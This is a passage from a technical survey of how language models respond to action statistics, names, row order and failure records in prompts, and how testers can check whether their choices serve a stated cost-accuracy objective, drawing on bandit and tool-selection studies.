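A model that weighs the evidence should disregard figures it can identify as irrelevant, but models sometimes fail to do this when they estimate quantities. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced how irrelevant numbers in the prompt affect Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly each model preferred the correct option to the one that matched the irrelevant number. Low and high numbers seemed to act through much the same internal pathways. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) provides a benchmark for this anchoring bias, with tasks that include a demonstrably irrelevant number.

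Both works concern judgements about quantities, so they don't show that a table of irrelevant success rates would change which action a model takes. But they suggest comparing the marked block with no block, because a small influence may remain even in a model that understands the label.

Merely naming an action can also make a model more likely to choose it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this for records of failed tool calls. Agents usually keep a failed call and its error message in the prompt, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the mistake. Let *a* be the failed call. Gumaan compared its probability under three prompts: one with no record of the attempt, one with a record and a neutral reply such as "Call recorded", and one with a record and the real error message. The total change splits into two parts:

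copying = log π(*a* | neutral record) − log π(*a* | no record)

meaning = log π(*a* | failure record) − log π(*a* | neutral record)

If a model learns from the error, the meaning term should be negative and large enough to outweigh copying. In all six instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), the total was positive, so the record of a failure made the same call more likely. For SmolLM2-135M, copying contributed 21.7 and meaning 2.2. Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

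The small meaning term sometimes had the right sign. When models repaired programs, the meaning of Python's error messages slightly reduced the probability of writing the same program again. For SmolLM2-360M, meaning contributed −0.7 and copying +71.0. The copying term was much larger than for tool calls, partly because a program has many more tokens.

Further changes to the prompt support this distinction. A longer error message with a hint about the right argument made no clear difference, but including a second copy of the failed call in the message made repetition more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repeating them.

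Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks by itself. Of its failed calls, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed step from the prompt raised this share to 80%, because the model always output its most probable text and the prompt was now the same as before. Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut the share to 8%, but the model did not solve more tasks.

These models are tiny by current standards, and within each family the larger ones copied less, so the effect may be negligible in a leading model. The method is still useful for testing a statistics block. A tester can compare a prompt with no block, one that names the actions and says only that the system has used them, and one that includes the figures. The difference between the first two measures the effect of naming the actions, and the difference between the last two measures what the figures add.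 Naming should affect each action about equally in a block with one row per action, but in a raw log an action with 200 uses appears ten times as often as one with 20.

### Row order

The first option in a list has a large advantage when nothing else separates the options. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. In Wang's test with identical listings, both GPT-5.4 models favoured the first by about 72 points. In an earlier, exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

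A model with two identical tools has to pick one somehow, so these preferences aren't evidence of poor choices. A more useful test is whether the preference persists when one option is better. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested this in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* with five models and two email tools, only one of which could copy in a second recipient. The models picked the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials when the request didn't involve a copy, but when it did, all five picked the capable tool every time, even when it was listed second.

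That result depended on the rest of the description being equally clear. Li, Qiao and Gao also renamed the capable tool's main field from "to" to "recipient_id", which suggests an identifier instead of an email address. Three of the models then picked the tool in only 53% to 67% of the trials that required a copy. The name's meaning mattered here too, since replacing "to" with "receiver" in a separate comparison had little effect. *BiasBusters* (2025) likewise found that the best predictor of which tool a model selects is how closely the tool's description matches the request in meaning.

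The order of the options sometimes affected the choice despite the numbers. When Wang set praise against limits in ordinary sentences, nano picked a given tool 71 percentage points less often when it was listed first than when it was listed second. With the limits in labelled fields and no praise, the difference shrank to 20 points. When the inadequate tool lacked a required region or language, order made no difference. A model may therefore rely on position when the comparison is close or awkward and ignore it when the comparison is obvious, so a tester should swap the rows with both small and large gaps between the options.

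### What each test can and cannot rule out

If a model passes both versions of the reversed metric, neither habit nor picking the largest number can explain its choices, but it may still be using only the ranking. A model that reads the label and picks the best row would treat 78% against 77% the same as 78% against 62%, and would ignore the counts. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have overlooked the words "lower is better". Asking it separately which action makes fewer errors would show whether it can read the label.

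If praise without numbers shifts a model's choices, the shift doesn't require numbers. But the model might still use numbers when they are present, as nano's good choices between unpraised tools show.

If a prompt praises one tool but lists a higher success rate for another, the model's choice shows only how it responds to that wording and that difference in rates. A tester could vary the difference to find how many percentage points the praise can outweigh. If the model chooses the praised tool, it may have trusted the writer or just reacted to the words. Attributing the same praise to the tool's seller would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that considers the source should then give the praise less weight.

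If labelling the figures as sample data removes the shift, neither row order nor the mention of each action can have caused it, since both stay the same. But the model may only be following the label, and may not have used the figures before the label was added. If the shift persists, the model may have discounted the label, or the figures may have influenced its choice despite being irrelevant.

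Swapping the rows can rule out position as the cause of a particular choice. Randomising their order across trials is weaker, because it only balances position effects on average. A model that always picks the top of two rows will choose each action half the time, which looks the same as indifference.

A model could pass all five tests and still be unable to trade off accuracy against latency. Detecting this requires a test that changes the stated goal but keeps the figures the same.

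## Testing whether choices serve the stated objective

Changing only the stated goal is the strictest test of whether a model optimises for it. The row order, the largest number and the model's habits stay the same, so they cannot explain why the model switches actions.

### Changing the price of a second

Let the value of an action be

*V* = accuracy − λ × seconds,

where λ is the amount of accuracy that one second of waiting cancels out. A λ of 0.10 gives the goal used so far. Two actions are equally good when the difference in their accuracy equals λ times the difference in their latency. With the figures in the example table, Retrieve and the clarifying question tie at

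λ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (9.0 − 3.9) ≈ 0.014,

and Answer directly and Retrieve tie at

λ = (0.78 − 0.62) / (3.9 − 1.2) ≈ 0.059.

Asking is therefore best when λ is below about 0.014, retrieving is best between 0.014 and 0.059, and answering directly is best above 0.059. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| λ | Answer directly | Retrieve | Ask a clarifying question | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
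| 0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | Ask |
| 0.01 | 60.8 | 74.1 | 76.0 | Ask |
| 0.03 | 58.4 | 66.3 | 58.0 | Retrieve |
| 0.05 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 40.0 | Retrieve |
| 0.07 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 22.0 | Answer directly |
| 0.10 | 50.0 | 39.0 | −5.0 | Answer directly |

Only one number in the prompt changes from row to row. A phrase such as "speed is very important" would make a weaker test, because a model could pick the fastest action regardless of accuracy.

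These thresholds assume that the chooser accepts the displayed rates as accurate. The cautious chooser estimates 72.5% for the clarifying question and 76% for Retrieve, so it would never ask, because Retrieve looks both faster and more accurate. A tester can remove the ambiguity by showing 2,000 uses of every action while keeping each action's displayed rate the same. Both kinds of chooser then switch at almost the same values of λ.

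A model can pick the most accurate action when λ is 0 and the fastest when λ is 0.10 without doing any arithmetic. Retrieve is in the middle on both speed and accuracy, so a model might choose it as a compromise. Lowering Retrieve's displayed accuracy to 66% tests for this, because Retrieve is then never the best action, whatever the value of λ. Answering directly on about two thirds of questions and asking on the rest would take the same 3.9 seconds on average and get 70% right. At a λ of 0.02, for example, asking scores 67.0, answering directly 59.6 and retrieving 58.2.

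Wrong choices near a threshold lose little value. At a λ of 0.06, choosing "Retrieve" over "Answer directly" loses 0.2 points, while at 0.10 it loses 11. A tester should therefore report the average value lost as well as the number of wrong choices.

Ordinary code can compute the right answers for such a test. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), code outside the model also chooses the agent's actions. It scores each action by its expected gain minus weighted penalties, and the operator of a low-latency service can raise the weight on cost without retraining.

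Stating a penalty for each tool call in the prompt can improve a model's decisions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied when agents stop calling tools and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 questions. At λ = 0.05, the model's utility was 0.154 higher with the penalty stated than without help, and 0.213 higher than when an enforced rule decided when to stop. The comparison slightly favours the stated penalty because the older runs it was compared with lost a few percent of their responses to formatting errors and truncation. A gain at one penalty also doesn't show whether the model would call tools more often if the penalty were lower.

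### A game with a known best policy

The strongest evidence that models optimise the stated objective comes from Ding and colleagues' work on cost-aware agents. Their simplest task is a version of Pandora's Box, a classic search problem. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the prompt gives each box's probability of holding it. The model can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor γ, or commit to a box and end the game.

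Let *q* be the probability of the most likely box. Committing to it now is worth *q*. Checking it first is worth

γ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *W*),

where *W* is the value of the remaining game if the box turns out to be empty. *W* cannot exceed 1, so checking is worth at most γ, and committing is right whenever *q* is greater than γ. Otherwise the general rule is to check the most likely box.

This rule is exact with two boxes, because an empty first box reveals where the prize is. With three, committing a little sooner can be better. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and γ is 0.5. Checking the first box, then committing to the second if the first is empty, is worth 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.375. Committing to the first box immediately is worth 0.45, even though that is below γ. Ding and colleagues' full algorithm handles such cases by working backwards from the last box.

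Qwen3-8B, the only language model tested, matched the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering. It matched 23% of the time with reasoning alone and 20% with the probabilities alone.

The 23% is unsurprising, since a model without the probabilities cannot know which box to prefer. The effect of reasoning is more informative because the model had the same figures with and without it. In one game the probabilities were 0.04 for box A, 0.68 for B and 0.28 for C, with a γ of 0.2. Without reasoning, the model checked A, then B, and then guessed C. That plan's expected reward was about 0.05, against 0.68 for committing to B immediately. The prize happened to be in C, so committing to B would have earned nothing, and a tester who looked only at the reward would have preferred the worse policy.

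With reasoning, the model calculated that checking B first was worth 0.192, compared this with 0.68, and committed to B. Picking the largest number in the prompt would also lead to B, but it would not determine whether to check B first or commit to it, because that depends on γ. Following a template like this is therefore a poor explanation for a match rate of 94%.

### Deciding when to retrieve

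The boxes come with exact probabilities, but an assistant has to estimate them. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues corrected the model's stated confidence with isotonic regression, which converts it to a probability and never gives a higher confidence a lower probability. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, this cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.618 to 0.029. Without retrieval, the model answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly, so the original error of 0.618 means it was extremely overconfident.

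Ding and colleagues drew a separate γ between 0.1 and 0.65 for each of 1,000 questions. Under the earlier rule, *p*(retrieve) × γ ≥ *p*(direct), a model whose retrieval succeeds 58% of the time should retrieve at a γ of 0.2 only if its chance of answering correctly without retrieval is below about 12%. At a γ of 0.6, the cut-off rises to about 35%.

| Method | Retrieval rate | Accuracy | Average reward |
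|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with reasoning and the calibrated probability | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

All three agents knew the discount factor and the success rate with retrieval, so the last row isolates the effect of adding an estimate of the probability of answering correctly without retrieval. The estimate barely changed how often the agent retrieved, but it changed which questions the agent retrieved for. Ding and colleagues plotted every decision against the discount factor and the estimated probability. The decisions had little visible structure until the agent was given the estimate, when they fell on either side of a clear boundary close to the rule's cut-off.

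This comes close to an objective-switch test, because the boundary slopes with γ as it should. However, each question appeared with only one γ, so the plot cannot show whether the model's answer to the same question changes when γ does.

The calibrated probability increased reward by only 0.010, while allowing the model to reason had increased it by 0.039. A random mix of the two fixed policies at the same retrieval rates would earn about 0.218, so both reasoning agents look much better than chance. But some of that lead probably doesn't come from choosing well, because the agent that retrieved almost every time also beat the policy of always retrieving by 0.031.

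### The same file at different prices

A second task repeats each problem at several prices, as an objective-switch test requires. The model has to answer a question about a data file without knowing how the file is laid out. Three settings are uncertain: which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, and whether to skip the first row. The model can run a test that reveals one setting, or write code that assumes particular settings and see whether it works. Every test multiplies the final reward by *d*ᵤ and every code attempt by *d*꜀, where

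*d*꜀ = *d*ᵤ^ρ.

A code attempt costs as much as ρ tests. Ding and colleagues gave the model each file at ρ values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

A simplified case shows where the choice should switch. Suppose only one setting is uncertain and has two possible values, the likelier of which is right with probability 0.67. Testing first earns *d*ᵤ × *d*꜀. Writing code straight away earns *d*꜀ if the guess is right and *d*꜀² if the model needs a second attempt. Guessing is therefore better when

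0.67 + 0.33 × *d*꜀ > *d*ᵤ.

If *d*ᵤ is 0.9, the left side is 0.98 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.94 at ρ = 2, so the model should guess in both cases. At ρ = 4, the left side drops to 0.89, so the model should test.

File names partly indicated the settings. A small separate network learned to predict the settings from the name and was right 67% of the time on average, about as often as the randomness in the data allowed. In the *Calibrate-Then-Act* condition, the prompt listed the predicted probabilities. This raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without training the language model, and the model became more inclined to test as the penalty for code increased.

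Ding and colleagues also trained the model on this task by reinforcement learning, with and without the probabilities in the prompt. The two versions earned similar average rewards, 0.268 with the probabilities and 0.259 without, but their behaviour differed more. The model trained without the probabilities always ran a test before its first code attempt, however large the penalty for testing, even though its training data contained the link between file names and settings. The model trained with them adjusted its behaviour to the penalty.

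The next table gives the reward of the model trained with probabilities minus that of three alternatives. Asterisks mark differences with *p* below 0.01.

| Cost of a code attempt | Minus always testing first | Minus always coding first | Minus training without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a test | +0.085* | +0.015 | +0.022* |
| 1 test | +0.051* | +0.006 | +0.012* |
| 2 tests | +0.017* | +0.015 | +0.003 |
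| 4 tests | −0.002 | +0.029* | −0.001 |

This is what we would expect if the model were optimising its objective. When the penalty for code is small, guessing is worthwhile and the probabilities help. When the penalty equals that of four tests, testing first is usually right, so a model that always does it does no worse. Neither fixed routine did well at every penalty level, while the model trained with the probabilities was never significantly worse than the alternatives.

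The wording of the prompts could explain a small part of the result. The prompt with probabilities said that the model could use them as default assumptions, while the other prompt mentioned that it could check. This difference might encourage guessing in general, but it would not make the model guess less as code became more expensive.

False probabilities made the trained model worse, which is further evidence that it used them. When Ding and colleagues swapped the probabilities of right and wrong settings and raised the wrong ones to 95%, the average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.203 and code attempts rose from 1.46 to 2.26 per file. With noisy or uniform probabilities, the reward was 0.251, slightly lower than after training with no probabilities, so poor estimates may be worse than none. Ding and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as robust to moderate errors.

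One published reasoning trace also shows that a model can account for penalties correctly and still choose imperfectly. At a ρ of 4, the trained model correctly treated one code attempt as carrying the same penalty as four tests, and decided to test first. It tested the column separator, whose likeliest value had a probability of 0.85, and the quotation mark, whose likeliest value had a probability of 0.59. It did not test whether to skip a row, though the likeliest answer had a probability of only 0.61. Since all tests carried the same penalty, testing the row setting would have been more useful than testing the separator.

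### When the number of trials should matter

*Calibrate-Then-Act* presents its probabilities without counts, as if they were equally reliable, but a statistics block usually mixes well-tested actions with rarely tried ones. Suppose one action averages 0.60 over 100 trials and another averages 0.50 over 4. A greedy chooser takes the first, but the second might be better, and the only way to find out is to try it more often.

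UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. In the form given in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), it picks the action with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of trials of that action and *t* is the number of trials overall. Here *t* is 104, so the scores are

0.60 + √(2 ln 104 / 100) ≈ 0.90 and 0.50 + √(2 ln 104 / 4) ≈ 2.02.

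UCB1 takes the second action. The 2.02 is a priority score, not a success rate, so it can exceed 1. If the second action kept averaging 0.50, UCB1 would choose it 54 times in a row before returning to the first. The rule is appealing because its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve in general.

Whether the bonus is appropriate depends on the objective. If only one choice remains, there is no reason to favour an uncertain action, because the model can't use what it learns. If 10,000 choices remain, discovering a better action is worth a few poor results. A tester can therefore keep the figures fixed and vary the stated number of remaining choices. A greedy model will choose the same way regardless, but a model that explores to improve its later choices should try the rarer action more often when more choices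 remain.

The cautious chooser and UCB1 use the counts in opposite ways. In the example table, the clarifying question has only 20 uses, so the cautious chooser marks it down and UCB1 ranks it first. The right response to a low count depends on whether the goal is to do well on the next question or over many questions, so a model that responds to counts is not necessarily using them well.

### Training models to explore

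Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks with five arms. The prompt listed the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, and asked the model to reason before choosing. One training method used worked examples of the UCB calculation. The others used reinforcement learning, with rewards either for good results or for making the same choice as UCB. Their version of UCB has a smaller bonus,

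0.5 × √(ln *t* / *n*),

which would return to the better-tested action in the example above after 24 picks instead of 54.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 runs of 300 rounds. The last column gives the rate of suffix failures.

| Chooser | Average reward | Picked the best arm | Made the greedy choice | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
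| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

Before training, the model explored too much, whereas GPT-4, given a similar summary, had almost always chosen the action with the highest average. Training made the model greedier and improved its average performance. Models that learned from UCB did slightly better than UCB.

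Chen and colleagues warn that this gain came with a higher risk of abandoning the best arm early. The evidence is only suggestive, because 9.4% is just 6 of 64 runs, compared with 3 for UCB and none for the untrained model.

The model's written reasoning helps explain the pattern. After training to match UCB, it mentioned a slightly different bonus in 98% of its explanations:

*C* × √(ln(*n* + 1) / *n*), where *C* is a constant.

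UCB's bonus contains *t*, so it keeps growing while an arm is not pulled, and the algorithm eventually tries the arm again. The learned bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and the second action in the example had succeeded in only 1 of its 4 trials. UCB scores it at 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, against 0.71 for the first action, and so chooses it again. The learned rule scores it at 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.57. That score stays the same until the action is tried again, so the model would not return to it as long as the first action kept averaging 0.60.

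The model did not follow even this formula exactly. It often made arithmetic errors, and when its choice differed from the formula's, it took the greedy option more than 86% of the time. Another model, trained on worked examples with success-or-failure rewards, miscalculated with negative rewards and then did not use the results. A correct formula in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence about how a model chooses, a problem related to the knowing-doing gap.

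Chen and colleagues suggest that the training reward encouraged the shortcut. As a run goes on, UCB's bonuses shrink and its choices become greedier, reaching 95.4% greedy over 300 rounds. A model that always took the action with the highest average would therefore earn most of the reward for matching UCB. It would also score well on a test that measured agreement with UCB on ordinary histories. A better test would use histories on which the two rules disagree, such as one where one action averages 0.60 over 100 trials and another averages 0.50 over 4.

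Greedy choice may still serve the objective. These trained models suit a developer who wants the highest average reward over 300 rounds. Someone running a single deployment could be stuck with an inferior action for months after an unlucky start, and might prefer a method with a slightly lower average and fewer bad runs. The prompt should specify whether average reward or avoiding bad runs matters more.

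### Plausible answers from an inconsistent process

A sensible choice in one setting can also conceal a process that gives incompatible answers in another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds

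(1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1

to the expected prize, and there is no last toss, so the expected prize is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small amounts to play.

Huang and colleagues asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. These answers might suggest that the models share people's caution about large but improbable prizes.

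The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if no heads had appeared. This made the expected prize $20 + $1 = $21. They classed 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematical answer, and most of those bid exactly $21.

The two sets of bids are inconsistent. Stopping the game early can only reduce the prize, so nobody who prefers more money should bid more for the shortened game than for the original. Yet the figures imply that at least 12 models bid $10 or less for the original and more than $10 for the shortened game. Neither caution about rare prizes nor doubt about whether the organiser could pay can explain this. If the organiser had only $512, both games would be worth $10.

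A likelier explanation is that models calculate a bid when the expected value is finite and fall back on a familiar, reasonable-looking number when it is infinite. Knowing the expected value does not seem to determine the bid in the original game, since 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids when Huang and colleagues asked them to calculate the expected value first.

Other changes also led many models to bid at a limit set by the prompt. Given $10,000 and 100 plays, 13 models at the same temperature bid exactly $100 per play, the most they could afford for all 100. Asking the models to imagine being human changed some of this behaviour, but at a temperature of 0 it left 73 of 112 response patterns unchanged.

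These results should be read with some caution. The prompt never stated an objective, so neither $10 nor $21 is wrong by itself, and only the combination is inconsistent. The labels for human-like behaviour come from earlier research, not from people who answered the same prompts. Most models had their reasoning mode switched off, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* found that reasoning made a very large difference on a similar task. But bidding $21 is encouraging for an assistant that should maximise a stated value, because the models did the calculation when they could.

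A tester can adapt the two-game comparison to the assistant by raising Retrieve's displayed latency from 3.9 to 6 seconds and changing nothing else. This edit cannot make the option more attractive under any goal that values accuracy and speed, so Retrieve's choice share should not rise at any λ. The tester can run this check even if the developer has never decided how to weigh latency against accuracy.

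## When the statistics do not move the choice, and what helps

For some models, the choice share hardly changes even when the tester edits the statistics so that a different action is clearly best. The model may favour an action for its name, repeat whichever action appears most often in its log, avoid actions it has never tried, or calculate the right answer and then choose something else. Each fault produces a different pattern in the data, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

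### Preferences that come before the figures

A tester can find a prior preference by deleting the statistics block and rerunning the prompts. If the assistant answers directly on 90% of questions without figures, 90% with the true figures and 88% with figures altered to strongly favor Retrieve, the figures have little effect on its choices.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an almost total preference of this kind. They used Qwen3 models as judges to compare two answers to a question and pick the better one, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. In one test, they let the model choose whether to reason first by asking for a one-word reply on whether it needed to. The last column of the table compares the number of tokens this judge used with the number used by a judge that never reasons.

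| Qwen3 model | Chose to reason | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Relative cost of the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 99.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 |
| 4B | 99.5% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| 8B | 99.9% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 |

This is strong evidence of a prior preference, but it is no evidence that the models ignore statistics, because the question listed no costs or success rates. Reasoning also raised accuracy overall, so "yes" was a sensible reply for a judge that was not asked to save tokens. But the gains came mostly in mathematics and coding, while on safety and knowledge questions reasoning helped little or even lowered accuracy. A more selective judge could have saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

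The remedy that Zhang and colleagues tested takes the decision away from the judge. RACER, their router, is a small neural network that reads a numerical representation of the question and both answers, then switches reasoning on or off. In simplified form, its training maximises

accuracy − λ × (average cost − *C*),

where *C* is the budget. Here λ is a price on cost, like the price of a second in the assistant's goal, but the training procedure sets it. The price rises when the router overspends and falls towards zero when the budget is loose. The full method also gives extra weight to cases with low accuracy or high cost, as protection against a change in the mix of questions.

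With a pair of Llama-based judges, never reasoning gave 67.3% accuracy, and always reasoning gave 79.9% with about four times the compute. RACER, which reasons only on some cases, reached 79.4% with about twice the compute of never reasoning. Turning reasoning on at random, as often as RACER did, gave 73.0%, so about half of RACER's gain over never reasoning came from picking the right cases and the rest from reasoning more often.

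An action's name can create a preference nearly as strong. Austin and colleagues tested whether two instructions would reduce the effect of misleading names in their bandit tasks. In the first, they warned the model that names might not match rewards. In the second, they also told it to make sure to explore. For Qwen3-32B and OLMo in the table, the names were ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest". For Gemini, they were clothes that did or did not suit the weather. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

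| Model and task | Names | No instruction | Warning | Warning and instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain bandit | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain bandit | Misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | Misleading | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | Helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
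| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | Misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Rewards had no noise in these runs, so a chooser that tries each arm once and then stays with the best one has a regret of 0.15. The instruction to explore brought all three models fairly close to 0.15, whatever the arms were called. This instruction limits the harm from misleading names, but it also removes most of the benefit of helpful ones. The warning alone was less reliable. In a farming task with misleading names, it raised Qwen3-32B's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. Each condition had only ten runs, so chance may explain some of the rise.

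The instruction probably worked by putting evidence in the prompt. OLMo had never tried a second item of clothing when the names were misleading. With both instructions, it tried an average of 2.9 of the three items.

The format of the record also affected regret. In the farming task with misleading names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.82 when the prompt gave the raw history and 0.28 when it gave averages and counts. In the plain bandit with misleading ranks, averages and counts helped less, lowering regret from 1.00 to 0.79.

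The sign of the rewards also mattered. Subtracting 100 from every reward leaves the gaps between the arms unchanged but turns an average of 75 into −25. With this change, Qwen3-32B's regret in the plain bandit fell from 0.79 to 0.17 with misleading ranks and rose from 0.00 to 0.15 with helpful ones. A negative first result seems to make the model try another arm, regardless of the first arm's name. A developer could try printing each action's results as a difference from the average, so that poor actions have negative figures. This suggestion extrapolates from the experiment, and a model that reacts to a minus sign may not be comparing the figures.

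Replacing the names with random strings shows how much of a model's weak response to the statistics is due to the names. In the clothing task, this brought Qwen3-32B's regret to 0.16, close to the ideal. OLMo's regret was still 0.47, and it tried only 1.2 of the three arms on average, so misleading names could not have been its only problem.

### Repeated and untried actions

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured two tendencies that do not depend on names. Most of the tests used Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit tasks with coloured buttons. The prompt was a raw log of choices and rewards, so the model had to average the rewards itself.

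The first habit is *frequency bias*, choosing whichever action appears most often in the log, even if its rewards are low. To measure it, the researchers generated histories by choosing among ten buttons at random, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and asked the model for the next choice. They classed each choice as the most frequent action, the greedy one (the best so far) or neither. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the buttons.

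Gemma2 2B picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, and its certainty grew with the number of repetitions. The 27B model picked it 14% of the time and became less certain with repetition. If an assistant had this bias toward frequent actions, how often it chose each action would follow the number of log entries for that action and barely respond to their results. A statistics block with one row per action removes the repetition, but the "Uses" column still shows the count.

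The second habit is *greediness*. Schmied and colleagues tracked it with action coverage:

coverage at step *t* = actions tried at least once by step *t* / actions available.

Over 50 steps with ten buttons, Gemma2 2B tried 40% of the buttons and the two larger models tried 65%. These shares hardly grew after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45%. A promotion test on a full block would not detect this failure to try every button, because every row already has figures. In a live log, the failure appears as rows that stay at zero uses.

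One simple remedy, having the program try every action once before the model takes over, improved performance a great deal. An earlier preprint by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reports that it brought Gemma2 27B almost level with UCB. Once the models had some evidence about every action, they used it fairly well, so much of their apparent failure to respond to results came from actions with no recorded results. Trying everything is easy for an assistant with three actions but may be unacceptable for an agent with 200 tools, some of them slow or able to do harm. Schmied and colleagues suggest limiting the range of tools that such an agent starts with.

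Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning, with rewards for choices that paid off, reduced regret in the 2B and 9B models but only weakened the two habits. For the 2B model on histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, while choices that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%. The share for the action with the best results rose only from about 22% to 30%, so training mostly made the model's choices more varied. With many repetitions, the frequency bias remained high.

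Coverage fell early in training but ended 12% higher after 30,000 updates. Adding a reward for trying a new action during training raised coverage more, from 50% to 70%. Reasoning was essential, since the 2B model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that reasoned. In a separate comparison, imitating UCB's choices brought the 2B model close to UCB's regret.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at using figures it already has, as with the small model in *CALVERT* and the change in testing behaviour in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. This training requires access to the weights and a reward that matches the developer's goal. A developer using a closed model usually has to change the prompt or the surrounding code instead.

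### A correct calculation followed by a different choice

The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between what a model can work out and what it does. Schmied and colleagues measured it by asking Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate a score for each button and then act on the scores. They ran this on 64 bandits for 50 steps each, with up to 2,048 tokens per step.

A calculation counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the button whose true score was highest. A choice counted as optimal if it was that button, and as greedy if it was the button with the highest score among those already tried but not overall. The table gives the percentage of all choices in each category.

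| Calculation | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The first row adds up to about 90%, slightly more than the 87% in the paper's text. After calculating correctly, the model took the greedy action 64% of the time and the optimal action only 24%.

This gap is narrower than its name suggests, because the greedy and optimal actions can differ only if the highest score belongs to a button the model has not tried. So in those 58.1% of choices, the model correctly worked out that it should press an untried button next, but pressed one it had already tried. The result shows that writing out an exploration rule does not make a model follow it, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would ignore a success rate printed in a full table.

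To find the same fault in an assistant, a tester can ask for the calculation before the choice and compare the two. If the arithmetic is wrong, ordinary code can compute each action's score and add it to the statistics in the prompt. If the arithmetic is right but the model doesn't choose the action with the highest score, a better prompt may not be enough. The model could instead supply only its estimates, such as the chance that it can answer without a document, and code could calculate the scores and pick the action.

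Gemma2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues found similar habits in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are also several generations old. The fault may be rarer in current models. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra picked the action with the highest average every time, though the test did not require it to choose an action that had no score.

### Values inside the model

A model can also process information about which action is better without writing any of it down. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in three models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

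In the Grid task, the model moved through a 5 × 5 map towards a goal and could see only the neighbouring cells. In the WebShop task, it searched a simulated shop for a product that matched a request. Neither prompt had a statistics block, so the model had to judge the actions from what it had seen.

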